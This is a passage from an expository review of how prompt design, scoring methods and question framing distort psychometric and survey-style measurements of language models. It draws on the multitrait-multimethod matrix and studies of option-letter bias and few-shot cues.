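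The shared prompt is still a problem, because an effect that arises in the scoring can still make models agree. If a template causes several models to give unreadable answers to the same long questions, a rigid program marks them all wrong together, and the correlation between the models rises. Replacing the program with a judge solves that problem, but the judge is also the same for every model, so if it favours certain answers, it will reward them in every model. Hua and colleagues checked for this by using a second judge on ARC-Challenge, with nearly identical results, and by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they didn't need a judge, because a program that could recognise equivalent formulas gave the same average rank correlation between templates as the judge did, 0.96.

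## The multitrait-multimethod matrix applied to language models

Researchers need a way to separate the effect of a shared method, whether a prompt, a marking program or a judge, from the effect of the trait. Psychologists have been able to do this since 1959 by measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing the correlations.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method that could also be used to measure something else. A researcher needs at least two traits and two methods to separate their effects.

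Campbell and Fiske's method, applied mostly to people, can equally be applied to language models. Each model gets a score for every combination of trait and method, and the researcher correlates these scores across the models. The resulting table has four kinds of entry. Correlations for the same trait and the same method are reliabilities, which measure the agreement between a test and a repeat of it. Correlations for the same trait measured by different methods are validities. The other two kinds compare different traits, measured by either the same method or different methods.

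Reliability and validity differ in degree. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between maximally different ones. Two paraphrases of one questionnaire are very similar methods, so stable answers across them are weak evidence that the questionnaire measures the trait it is meant to measure.

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria. First, the validity correlations should be clearly above zero and reasonably large, which is evidence of convergent validity. The other three concern discriminant validity, or whether the tests distinguish the trait from other traits. A validity correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits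 should relate to one another in the same pattern under every method.

Most of the published data they examined fell short. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel, about as highly as each measure correlated with a repeat of itself. Hunger on the wheel and hunger in an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48. In another study, schoolchildren whose classmates rated them as courteous also tended to get high honesty ratings (0.74), but their courtesy ratings barely correlated with their courtesy scores on a word-association test (0.13).

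### A worked matrix

Suppose a researcher measures caution and wordiness in a group of models, once with a self-report questionnaire and once with human ratings of their conversations. In each of the four measures, the trait accounts for 0.5 of the variance, the method for 0.3 and random error for 0.2. The true correlation between caution and wordiness is 0.2. Each method shifts a model's caution and wordiness scores by the same amount, as when a model picks high numbers on the questionnaire regardless of the statement. The effects of the two methods are unrelated.

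The formula for common-method bias gives the entries. Measures of the same trait by different methods share only trait variance, so they correlate at 0.5. Measures of different traits by the same method correlate at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.4. When both trait and method differ, the correlation is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Repeating a measure reproduces the trait and method parts but not the error, so each reliability is 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8.

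| | Caution, questionnaire | Wordiness, questionnaire | Caution, ratings | Wordiness, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire | 0.8 | | | |
| Wordiness, questionnaire | 0.4 | 0.8 | | |
| Caution, ratings | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Wordiness, ratings | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The validity correlations of 0.5 are well above zero and higher than both 0.1 and 0.4, so the measures meet the first three criteria. The fourth criterion needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them, which leaves no pattern to compare.

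A researcher with only the questionnaire would find that caution and wordiness correlate at 0.4. Correcting for random error would raise this to 0.5, further from the true value of 0.2. With the whole matrix and the assumptions of this example, the researcher can recover the true value. The validity correlation equals the trait variance, 0.5. The correlation between different traits measured by different methods is 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by 0.5 gives the true correlation between the traits, 0.2, and subtracting 0.1 from the questionnaire correlation of 0.4 gives the method variance, 0.3.

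Swapping the trait and method variances gives a result like the one for the rats. The validity correlations fall to 0.3, while different traits measured by the same method correlate at 0.56.

Similar methods make the criteria easier to meet. If the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.5, the entries of 0.5 and 0.1 would rise to 0.65 and 0.25. The measures would look more valid without reflecting the trait any more than before. The two entries would still differ by 0.4, which is why Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could judge relative validity even when methods overlap.

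### Shifts that all the models have in common

All these correlations describe differences between models. If the questionnaire's wording raises every model's caution score by one point, models that scored 2, 3 and 4 now score 3, 4 and 5, and every entry in the matrix stays the same. A method effect changes the matrix only if it affects some models more than others.

The matrix also misses prompt-by-item effects that are the same in every model, because they shift every model's total by the same amount. To detect them, a researcher has to correlate across items and change the prompt, as in the three correlations described earlier.

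Later additions to the criteria still don't reveal a shift that is identical in every model. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a guideline that compares the average size of the correlations between traits under each method, but such a shift leaves those averages unchanged. When both methods use the same scale, comparing average scores is more useful. If two wordings of a questionnaire produce averages of 2.4 and 3.4, the wording has shifted the group's scores, even if the two sets correlate well.

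The matrix is suited to testing claims about differences between models, such as the claim that more cautious models are also wordier. It can't be used to explain why a group of models all give the same answer.

### Self-description and behavior in 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) measured five traits by three methods: the models' answers to a questionnaire, ratings of their behavior by people, and ratings by other models.

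Earlier studies had found that models' scores on human personality tests predicted their behavior poorly, perhaps because self-description is uninformative or because traits devised for people don't suit language models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 new items about model behaviors such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. In 240 of them, the model rated a statement about itself from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

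Contreras used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, on the 240 statements. It produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity. They were nearly identical in the first 15 runs and the last 15. The items within each factor were also highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of this consistency, at most 1) of at least 0.93. Choosing five factors was partly a judgment call. Contreras had planned to use a rule that gave 19 factors, many of them small and apparently due to method. The five chosen factors account for only 31 percent of the variance in the answers.

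To measure behavior, Contreras gave the models 20 everyday prompts, five times each, and collected 2,500 responses. Three models acted as judges and rated the responses, but never those of models from their own company. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses using the same five statements. The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
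|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

All of these are validity correlations, and self-report mostly fails the first criterion. The mean correlation between self-report and human ratings has a 95 percent interval of −0.07 to 0.18. Correcting for unreliable measurement raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71, but the other four traits stay between −0.18 and 0.26. Even for verbosity the evidence is mixed, because a model's self-description barely predicted how many words it wrote (0.12).

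Self-descriptions failed most clearly on guardedness, since people and judges agreed about it more than about any other trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

Self-report also does badly on the third criterion. Within the questionnaire, responsiveness correlated with boldness at −0.63 and deference with guardedness at −0.64. Both correlations are stronger than any between self-report and human ratings of the same trait, much as in the schoolchildren's data.

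People and judges agreed much more closely, but their methods overlap because both rated responses to the same 20 prompts. If some of those prompts drew unusually cautious responses from certain models, people and judges would both have given those models high ratings for caution. That would raise the correlation even if the models were no more cautious elsewhere.

Contreras also compared the questionnaire's two formats, direct statements and scenarios. Models' scores on the two formats were nearly uncorrelated for the same dimensions, with a mean correlation of −0.067. Each dimension had only five scenarios, so imprecise scores may explain part of this result, but they are unlikely to have hidden a strong common trait across all the dimensions.

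Campbell and Fiske listed three possible explanations for such a result: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not a single thing and the responses are specific to each procedure. Contreras raises a possibility close to the third, that a survey prompt brings out a survey-taking persona. The study did not vary the wording of the prompts, so it can't show how much of the gap between self-report and behavior comes from the survey format.

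Models' self-reports of responsiveness agreed much more with the judges' ratings than with people's ratings. Training may have given models a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. The link between self-reports and the judges' ratings remained after controlling for response length, formatting and use of exclamation marks.

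Contreras calls the result suggestive rather than established. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, which would not survive a correction for testing five traits. The data are also compatible with a single trait behind all three measures. The correlation between self-report and people should then be at least about 0.3, the product of the other two correlations, but with 25 models the observed 0.18 is not reliably lower. An earlier version of the analysis rejected this simpler explanation, but Contreras later found that it had not reversed the scores of items that ran in the opposite direction to the rest of their factor.

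All 25 models in the study rejected a deferential description of themselves, with average deference scores between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale. The study's correlations cannot explain this agreement, which could come from similar training or from the way the statements present deference. The narrow range may also have lowered the deference correlations, since correlations tend to be lower when test-takers vary little.

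### Tests designed for people

Some of the most favorable evidence comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Serapio-García and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 18 models. As Contreras describes it, the largest instruction-trained models' scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human benchmarks. Assigning a personality in the prompt also shifted the models' writing in the expected direction. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as high reliability and validity for 8 of the 18 models.

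Serapio-García and colleagues created their sample of test-takers by adding persona descriptions to the prompt. Jung and colleagues object that the results may depend on which personas they chose. Personas also change what the correlations mean. If one description suggests an outgoing person and another a shy one, a model that follows them consistently will answer two personality tests in the same way, and the scores will correlate. The correlation is good evidence that a capable model can stay in character, even when it moves from a questionnaire to writing. Contreras instead tested whether models that describe themselves differently without a persona also behave differently, so the two results are compatible.

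Jung and colleagues treated each model as a single test-taker. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They then asked the models to write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas.

The tests correlated with one another roughly as research on people predicts. The correlation was 0.47 between sexism and racism, and 0.43 between respect for authority and benevolent sexism, which portrays women as pure but in need of protection. It was −0.37 between concern for fairness and hostile sexism.

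Jung and colleagues present these figures as evidence of convergent validity, but in Campbell and Fiske's terms they are correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which method effects can distort. A model that gives the socially approved answer to every sensitive question will score low on sexism and racism and high on fairness, however it behaves elsewhere. The sample is also small. With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant in a conventional two-sided test, and none of the three did, although the researchers had predicted their directions.

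The correlations between the tests and behavior are closer to what Campbell and Fiske meant by validity. They were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire, but its reference letters had the highest sexism score. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive opinions trigger behavior learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter may not.

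The measures of behavior also have problems. In the housing task, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, recommended almost equally prosperous neighborhoods to Black and white users. It may have chosen haphazardly, in which case the measure partly reflects ability.

The sexism score for letters compares how often certain kinds of words appear in letters about women and men. The list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so ordinary possessive pronouns raise the communal count only in letters about women. All 16 models in this comparison scored above 1, the threshold for stereotyped language, and the pronouns probably raised every score. Correlations across models would largely not reflect an effect shared by all of them, although differences in how often models use pronouns could also change their ranking.

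These flaws make the negative correlations hard to interpret. But two studies with different traits and different measures of behavior both found little connection between models' questionnaire answers and their behavior. This is fairly strong evidence against using a questionnaire score as a substitute for observing behavior.

### Too few models, too closely related

The correlations in a matrix based on a few dozen models are imprecise. In the worked example, the measures met the third criterion because 0.5 is higher than 0.4. But with 25 models, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0.13 to 0.75, so researchers running a real study of that size could not distinguish the two values. Contreras estimates that detecting a true correlation of 0.40 with 80 percent probability would take about 50 models.

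Related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Verbosity, the trait for which self-report did best, was also the factor that depended most on one developer. When Contreras removed OpenAI's four models, the new version of the factor had a similarity of 0.61 to the old one, far below the 0.95 that researchers usually require to call two factors equivalent. The 16 models in Jung and colleagues' comparison with behavior came from only four companies (Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba), so an apparent relation between two traits may mostly reflect differences in how the companies train their models.

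Besides comparing the entries, psychologists often fit a statistical model with a separate factor for each trait and each method. With two traits and two methods, this is impossible without further assumptions, because the matrix has only six correlations between different measures and the full model has ten unknowns: four links to traits, four links to methods, the correlation between the traits and the correlation between the methods. The worked example could be solved only by assuming that the shares were equal and the methods unrelated.

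More traits and methods provide more correlations, but the full model remains hard to estimate. Marsh and colleagues report that it often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible results such as negative variances, even with simulated data designed to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable because they restrict the method effects, for instance by assuming that different methods are unrelated. Experts don't agree on which version to use. Marsh and colleagues propose going back to comparing correlations, after correcting them for measurement error. They demonstrate this on data from 18,047 students, more than 700 times as many as in Contreras's sample.

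### What counts as a different method

Whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A tendency to agree with any statement is a nuisance to someone measuring political attitudes, but as Campbell and Fiske pointed out, it is the trait itself for someone studying that tendency. Similarly, a persona in the prompt would usually be part of the method, but in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, personas supplied the differences in personality that the tests were supposed to detect.

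Campbell and Fiske recommended methods that are as independent as possible, with different sources of data, settings and scoring. Contreras calls one table a multitrait-multimethod matrix. It compares the new questionnaire with the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test. In both, the models rate statements about themselves, and Contreras used the same five-point scale so that the response format could not explain differences between the questionnaires. The table therefore compares traits within essentially one method.

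When methods are too similar, some of the variance becomes impossible to interpret. Campbell and Fiske give the example of a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, with some questions in words and others in pictures. One analysis attributed about a fifth of the systematic variance to the form of the questions and about a tenth to their subject. Another 61 percent was common to the whole test. This could reflect general technical competence, the multiple-choice format, the answer sheets or how motivated people were to do well. Similarly, when two prompts both ask language models for a number in a fixed format, the variance common to both could come from the trait being measured or from the format.

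Very different methods also have a drawback, because they may measure different things. Contreras's low correlations are a serious problem for using the questionnaire to predict behavior, but less of a problem for studying how models describe themselves, which is the use Contreras recommends.

### A geometric version of the matrix

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric version of the matrix in *Coordinates of Capability*. They would plot each of a model's answers as a point in a space, such as a political map with economic and social axes, so that measures of behavior become distances. For example, paraphrase instability is the average distance between a model's answers to reworded questions and the center of those answers. The framework combines nine measures from earlier research into three main dimensions: how unstable the answers are, where they lie and how well they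 cover opposing views. It is meant for opinions and other matters of degree, not for arithmetic or code.

The paper's matrix has three traits as rows and four methods as columns: a direct question, paraphrases, other languages and personas. Its cells contain the names of measures, where Campbell and Fiske's matrix would have correlations. The researchers did not test any models, so the matrix is a plan for organizing an evaluation and does not yet provide evidence that the measures are valid.

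The paper calls the three dimensions orthogonal, or independent, but some of the measures are probably related. The width of a model's range of answers is a measure of position, but a model whose answers vary widely when the wording changes will also tend to have a wide range. The measures of instability should agree with one another, but the score for differences between languages makes this less likely because it divides a distance by paraphrase instability. If two models shift equally between languages, the one whose answers vary more under paraphrasing gets the lower score.

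Unlike the classical matrix, the geometric approach can detect a shift that is the same in every model, because it measures how far a prompt moves each model from its own usual position. But these distances don't record the direction of the shift. Ten models that a persona moves in the same direction can have the same sensitivity scores as ten models that it moves in different directions, even though the persona moves only the first group toward a common view. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the models' coordinates before reducing them to distances.

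## Answer formats, option labels and examples in the prompt

The letter in front of an answer can shift many models' answers in the same direction. In a typical multiple-choice prompt, the researcher lists the options as A, B, C and D and ends with "Answer:". The researcher then takes the letter with the highest logit (the model's raw score) as the answer, or converts the four logits into probabilities.

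The logit for A depends partly on the option that A stands for. It may also depend on the letter itself, since A is more common than D in ordinary text, and on the option's place in the list. If these influences simply add up, then:

logit of a letter = support for the option's content + preference for the letter + preference for the position

The researcher sees only the sum. Suppose three models say whether the government should fund libraries. On content alone, the first leans toward "no" by 0.5 logits, the second leans toward "no" by 0.2 and the third leans toward "yes" by 0.3. Each model also adds 1 to whichever option has the letter A. Their probabilities of answering "yes", in percent, are:

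| Model | Content alone | "Yes" is A | "No" is A | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38 | 62 | 18 | 40 |
| Second | 45 | 69 | 23 | 46 |
| Third | 57 | 79 | 33 | 56 |

The models disagree about libraries, but all three favor "yes" in one order and "no" in the other. Averaging the two orders makes the disagreement visible again, but it also moves the probabilities toward 50 percent, and moves them further when the letter has a larger effect. If each model added 5 to A instead of 1, all three averages would be within half a percentage point of 50.

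### A-bias in answers to census questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about matters such as sex, education, health insurance and work. They asked each question with the options in every possible order, or in a sample of orders where there were too many, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. They defined a model's A-bias on a question as:

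A-bias = P(the model picks A) − 1/k

Here k is the number of options, and the probability is an average over the orders. A model that responds only to content picks each letter equally often, so its A-bias is zero. With two options, a model that always picks A has an A-bias of 0.5.

Every model had a substantial bias toward the letter A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which picked A almost every time. It was about as strong in instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) as in base models. It remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list, so position alone can't explain it. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

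The researchers then averaged the probability of each actual answer over all the orders. After this adjustment, the base models gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question or the model's size. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models' adjusted answers did not reflect this difference.

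Near-uniform answers can make models look misleadingly similar. If one group of people splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10, any model that gives each answer half the time will look more like the first group, whatever the question is about. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' answers to opinion polls were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and that the models poorly reflected people over 65 and widowed people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later showed that, within their demographic categories, the closest groups had the most even answers to those polls and the poorly reflected groups had the least even. The models may have resembled the same groups because none of them was responding much to the questions.

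The base models may still have had leanings despite their uniform averages, because a strong letter preference can hide a real leaning when answers are averaged over option orders, as in the library example. This explanation is most convincing for the smallest models and less so for the larger base models, whose averages were also close to uniform even though their letter preferences were weaker.

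Instruction-tuned models were a partial exception because their adjusted answers varied much more from question to question, though they were usually no closer to the census. Instruction tuning clearly brought the answers closer only in models with more than about 70 billion parameters. Even GPT-4, which came closest, was nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. In the opinion polls, the link between even answers and apparent similarity also did not hold for Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, but only before the averaging. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence about how early survey studies went wrong than about current assistants.

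### Letter and position preferences in later models

Later research suggests that models often prefer certain option letters and positions, but that these preferences differ between models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the earlier studies and concludes that the size of this bias is well established but its direction is disputed. It describes the preference as specific to each model.

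*SCOPE* (2025) found that several GPT, Llama and Gemini models tended to pick the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro clearly preferred the third. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), some models avoided D instead of favoring A, although the experiment could not show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) instead had models write multiple-choice questions and choose where to put the correct answer. Llama models favored A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favored B, and Gemini models favored B and C. Nearly all the models underused D.

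The order of options often has little effect on recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to give in to users, includes a check on this. In 82.7 percent of model-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts, 12 of which reversed the order. The first option had an average advantage of only 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5 mini was the main exception, and the position it favored depended on the answer format. It shifted toward the last option by 23.3 points when the question required a yes or no, but toward the first by 15.8 points when it could restate its view freely.

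Order effects can also run in one direction throughout a study. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used language models to simulate the survey answers of demographic groups and reversed the answer scale in half of the samples. The original order produced higher values in every group, by an average of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the study had used only that order, all the groups would have appeared to lean the same way. The paper attributes the shift to the base model used for the simulations, so the result is better evidence about agreement among simulated people than about agreement among different models.

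Other layout changes also affect models unequally. In *PsychiatryBench*, some exam questions grouped several patient cases under one list of possible answers. The researchers also presented each case separately with the same list. Between the two layouts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between right and wrong on 4 percent of the cases, GPT-5 on 6 percent and DeepSeek-R1 on 22 percent. DeepSeek-R1 did better when the cases were separate, so presenting them together made it look less like the other two models.

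### How much agreement a letter can add

A simple calculation shows when letter preferences matter. Suppose two models have no view on a set of four-option questions and choose independently, apart from their letter preferences. Each divides its remaining choices equally among the other letters, except in the last row, where both choose equally among A, B and C:

| Letter preferences | Questions with matching answers |
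|---|---|
| Neither has any | 25% |
| Both pick A 40% of the time | 28% |
| One picks A and the other C, each 40% of the time | 24% |
| Both pick A 70% of the time | 52% |
| One picks A and the other C, each 70% of the time | 16% |
| Both never pick D | 33% |

A preference for certain option letters raises agreement between models only if they share it, and a moderate shared preference raises agreement very little, while different preferences lower it. So evidence that models are sensitive to option letters is not enough to show that letters explain why they agree. The effect should also be smaller on questions where models strongly favor one answer, because a letter preference changes only close decisions.

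Shuffling the options separately for each model stops a shared preference for option A from leading the models to the same content. If all the models receive the same shuffled test, the preference balances out in the totals but can still make the models match on individual questions. A study that uses one shuffled test may therefore give a fair estimate of how often models choose liberal answers and still exaggerate how often two models agree.

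*CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 ethical dilemmas, each with ten possible responses that represented different cultural regions, and rotated the regions through the ten positions. The association between position and choice was negligible for every region (Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1, was between 0.05 and 0.09). These values combine all 17 models, so opposite position preferences may have cancelled out. The models tended to favor the response for Nordic Europe, and the rotation makes it very unlikely that option order produced that preference.

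Position also matters outside multiple-choice tests. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers selected from documents. In the median document, which had 70 sentences, each model and reader selected 14. Two models had 8.7 of these in common, and two readers had 4.1. Most of this overlap came from where the sentences appeared. When the overlap expected from each sentence's length and depth in the document was subtracted, the models still agreed with one another more than readers did, from 1.4 times the human level for the least capable models to 4.4 times for the most capable.

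### Task instructions and option symbols

Schwager and colleagues compared the effects of four parts of the prompt in one experiment. They had 13 instruction-tuned open-weight models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, answer two personality questionnaires while playing five personas. For each persona, the researchers wrote or collected five supposedly equivalent versions of each of the four parts, which were the persona description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols. The symbols were 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, and x1 to x5. Combining all the versions gives 625 prompts for each persona and item, or 3,125 for each item across the five personas.

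For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability of every point on the five-point answer scale. They compared these distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving all the probability from 3 to 4 gives a distance of 1, and moving half of it gives 0.5. On the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between equivalent prompts was 0.50 to 1.05 points, depending on the model.

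The researchers then calculated how much of the total variation each part of the prompt explained, called R² here, and combined the results:

artifact share = sum of R² for the four equivalent parts / (sum of R² for the four equivalent parts + R² for the persona)

A share above 50 percent means that changes meant not to affect the answer explained more of the variation than changing the persona did. The share was above 50 percent for some items on the Big Five Inventory, even in the 14-billion-parameter models. On the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, the median share was between 80 and 100 percent in most of the models.

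The formula divides the combined R² of four parts of the prompt by the total for those four parts and the persona. If the persona has an R² of 0.20 and each of the other four parts has 0.06, the artifact share is 0.24 / 0.44, or 55 percent, even though the persona matters more than any other single part. The share also depends on how much the personas reveal about the traits. One persona describes a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and late-night coding, which gives a model little basis for rating her narcissism.

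In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. This was true even though some of the persona rewording was loose, which should have exaggerated its effect. For example, the original description of the photographer says that she sometimes puts off financial reviews, while one supposedly equivalent version gives her "financial struggles" and "economic pressure".

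The study tested only small models, with reasoning switched off, and never reversed the order of the options. It also read each answer from the probabilities of the option symbols at the start of the response, which may not match what a model would write. Most of the models gave 10 to 15 percent of the probability to text that was not an option, and the two larger Ministral models gave more than 30 percent. Poor compliance with the format can't fully explain the shifts in answers, though, because Qwen3-8B gave almost no probability to anything but the options and its answers still moved by 0.63 points on average.

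The results are evidence that the format affects answers, but they don't establish that it makes models agree. The distances don't measure the direction in which answers changed, and the model families differed, with Qwen models especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the option symbols.

### Examples in the prompt

Putting worked examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. The examples show the answer format, but they can also suggest which answer to give.

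Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, showed this with meaningless questions. Their test, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 strings of random words, each with four random answers, one of which they counted as correct. Guessing should therefore score 25 percent. They then put the correct answer in the same position in the test questions and the five examples, so a model could score well by always choosing that position. The 13 open-weight models averaged between 40 and 95 percent. Some, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, referred to the examples in their reasoning, while others followed the pattern without mentioning it.

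GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B, a model from Nvidia, each scored about 95 percent, so they must have given the same answer to at least 90 percent of the questions. They agreed because both could pick up the pattern in the prompt, not because of anything in the questions or any shared knowledge or opinions about the content. This is an extreme case, because ordinary tests don't put every correct answer in one place, but examples with an uneven mix of answers could have a similar, weaker effect. The paper's text reports accuracy of around 25 percent when the correct positions were random, although its detailed table gives much higher figures for what it calls the original order.

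The comparison of three prompts in *PsychiatryBench* is a more realistic case. The prompts were apparently instructions for judges, since the psychiatric questions themselves came without examples. The table gives the number of matches out of 66 for each pair of models, including LearnLM, a Google model for education:

| Pair | Basic prompt | Prompt with examples | Prompt in the style of GPT-4.5 |
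|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and LearnLM | 56 | 62 | 41 |
| Llama and LearnLM | 56 | 59 | 12 |
| Llama and DeepSeek | 50 | 57 | 13 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT and Llama | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT and LearnLM | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Among the three models other than GPT, matches rose from 82 percent with the basic prompt to 90 percent with the prompt that included examples, but fell to 33 percent with the third prompt. The gain with examples was modest, and that prompt's wording may also have differed from the basic prompt's in other ways.

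The zeros for GPT look more like a systematic difference in how GPT used the scale or formatted its output than like 66 separate disagreements. In a related comparison, GPT-4o mini gave five models average scores 16 to 21 points lower than Llama's on a 100-point scale. A difference like that would prevent many exact matches even if the two judges ranked the answers similarly. Whatever the cause, the examples brought three models slightly closer together but not the fourth.

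The researchers preferred the prompt with examples because it produced high agreement, but it could just be the prompt that steers the models most strongly, as the examples in NonsenseQA did. Comparing the models' scores with psychiatrists' ratings under each prompt would help show whether it is also the most reliable.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) gives cleaner evidence about the effect of examples. It used language models to judge Korean customer-support conversations, with and without examples in the prompt. On rules with negative wording, examples raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.56 when the rules were in Korean and from 0.78 to 0.85 when they were in English. Agreement differed much more between Korean and English rules than between prompts with and without examples.

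Examples don't help every model, however. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five models on sorting news articles into categories. Llama 3.1 8B failed almost completely without examples but recovered with just one, while examples made little difference to Gemini and GPT-4o mini. Llama 4 Scout did worse as the number of examples grew. The study measured accuracy, not agreement, but its results suggest that examples increase agreement mainly when they teach the required format to a model that is performing poorly. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separated the examples could shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. The paper also cites earlier work in which the best order of examples for one model was often not the best for another.

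### Dashes instead of letters

Nowak and colleagues also proposed a format that gives models fewer cues. Every option has the same label, a dash, and the model must write out the full text of its answer. An embedding model then finds the option closest in meaning to that answer. The model being tested therefore can't favor "A" or learn from an example to answer "B".

On NonsenseQA, the new format lowered the average accuracy of each of the 13 models, to between 27 and 54 percent. Writing out the answer helped more than replacing the letters, and combining the two worked best. GPT-OSS-20B still averaged 54 percent, more than twice chance level. The options still appear in a fixed order, and the researchers acknowledge that the format does not remove position bias.

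They also tried it on five real benchmarks, moving the correct answer among the answer positions. The variance in accuracy across these versions fell by about two-thirds on average. It fell most on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and hardly changed on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

The effect on agreement between benchmarks was mixed. The researchers ranked the 13 models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings, once with letters and once with dashes. Most correlations were similar in both formats. Agreement increased between GPQA, the set of very difficult science questions, and both CommonsenseQA and the school science questions in ARC. It decreased between CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro, and between INCLUDE, a multilingual test, and the English benchmarks.

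Nowak and colleagues think the shared format had hidden a real difference between English and multilingual ability. That would be common-method bias, with some models scoring higher on both tests because they use option letters and examples well. The increases are also plausible, because a format that affects some models erratically adds noise and can hide a real relationship. But these explanations came after the results, and together they could explain a change in either direction. With only 13 models, a few changes of rank could also produce differences like these.

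The dash format itself also affects accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy from 55 to 43 percent and raised Gemma-3-12B's from 49 to 56 percent. Some of GPT-OSS-20B's drop may come from losing an unfair advantage, because the examples on this test also revealed the position of the answer. But the model also lost 9 points on GPQA, where the researchers left the examples unchanged. Copying out an answer exactly may suit some models better than others.

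## The framing of the question and the task around it

Even when a prompt has no option letters or examples, its question can create structure that researchers later attribute to the models. Suppose a researcher asks several models whether they would rather save a life in Peru or a life in Kenya, and accepts no other answer. After asking about enough pairs of countries, the researcher can rank the countries for every model, including a model that would have called the lives equally valuable if that answer had been allowed.

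The task around the question matters too. A model can choose between two countries in reply to a bare question or while writing a news article. A bare question is itself one context among many, so a study that uses only bare questions can't show what the models would choose in other contexts.

### Fitting values to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to argue that language models have coherent values and that these values become more alike as models become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and tested 18 open-weight and 5 commercial models. Each prompt presented two outcomes with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers generally asked each question ten times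 and showed the outcomes in both orders, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

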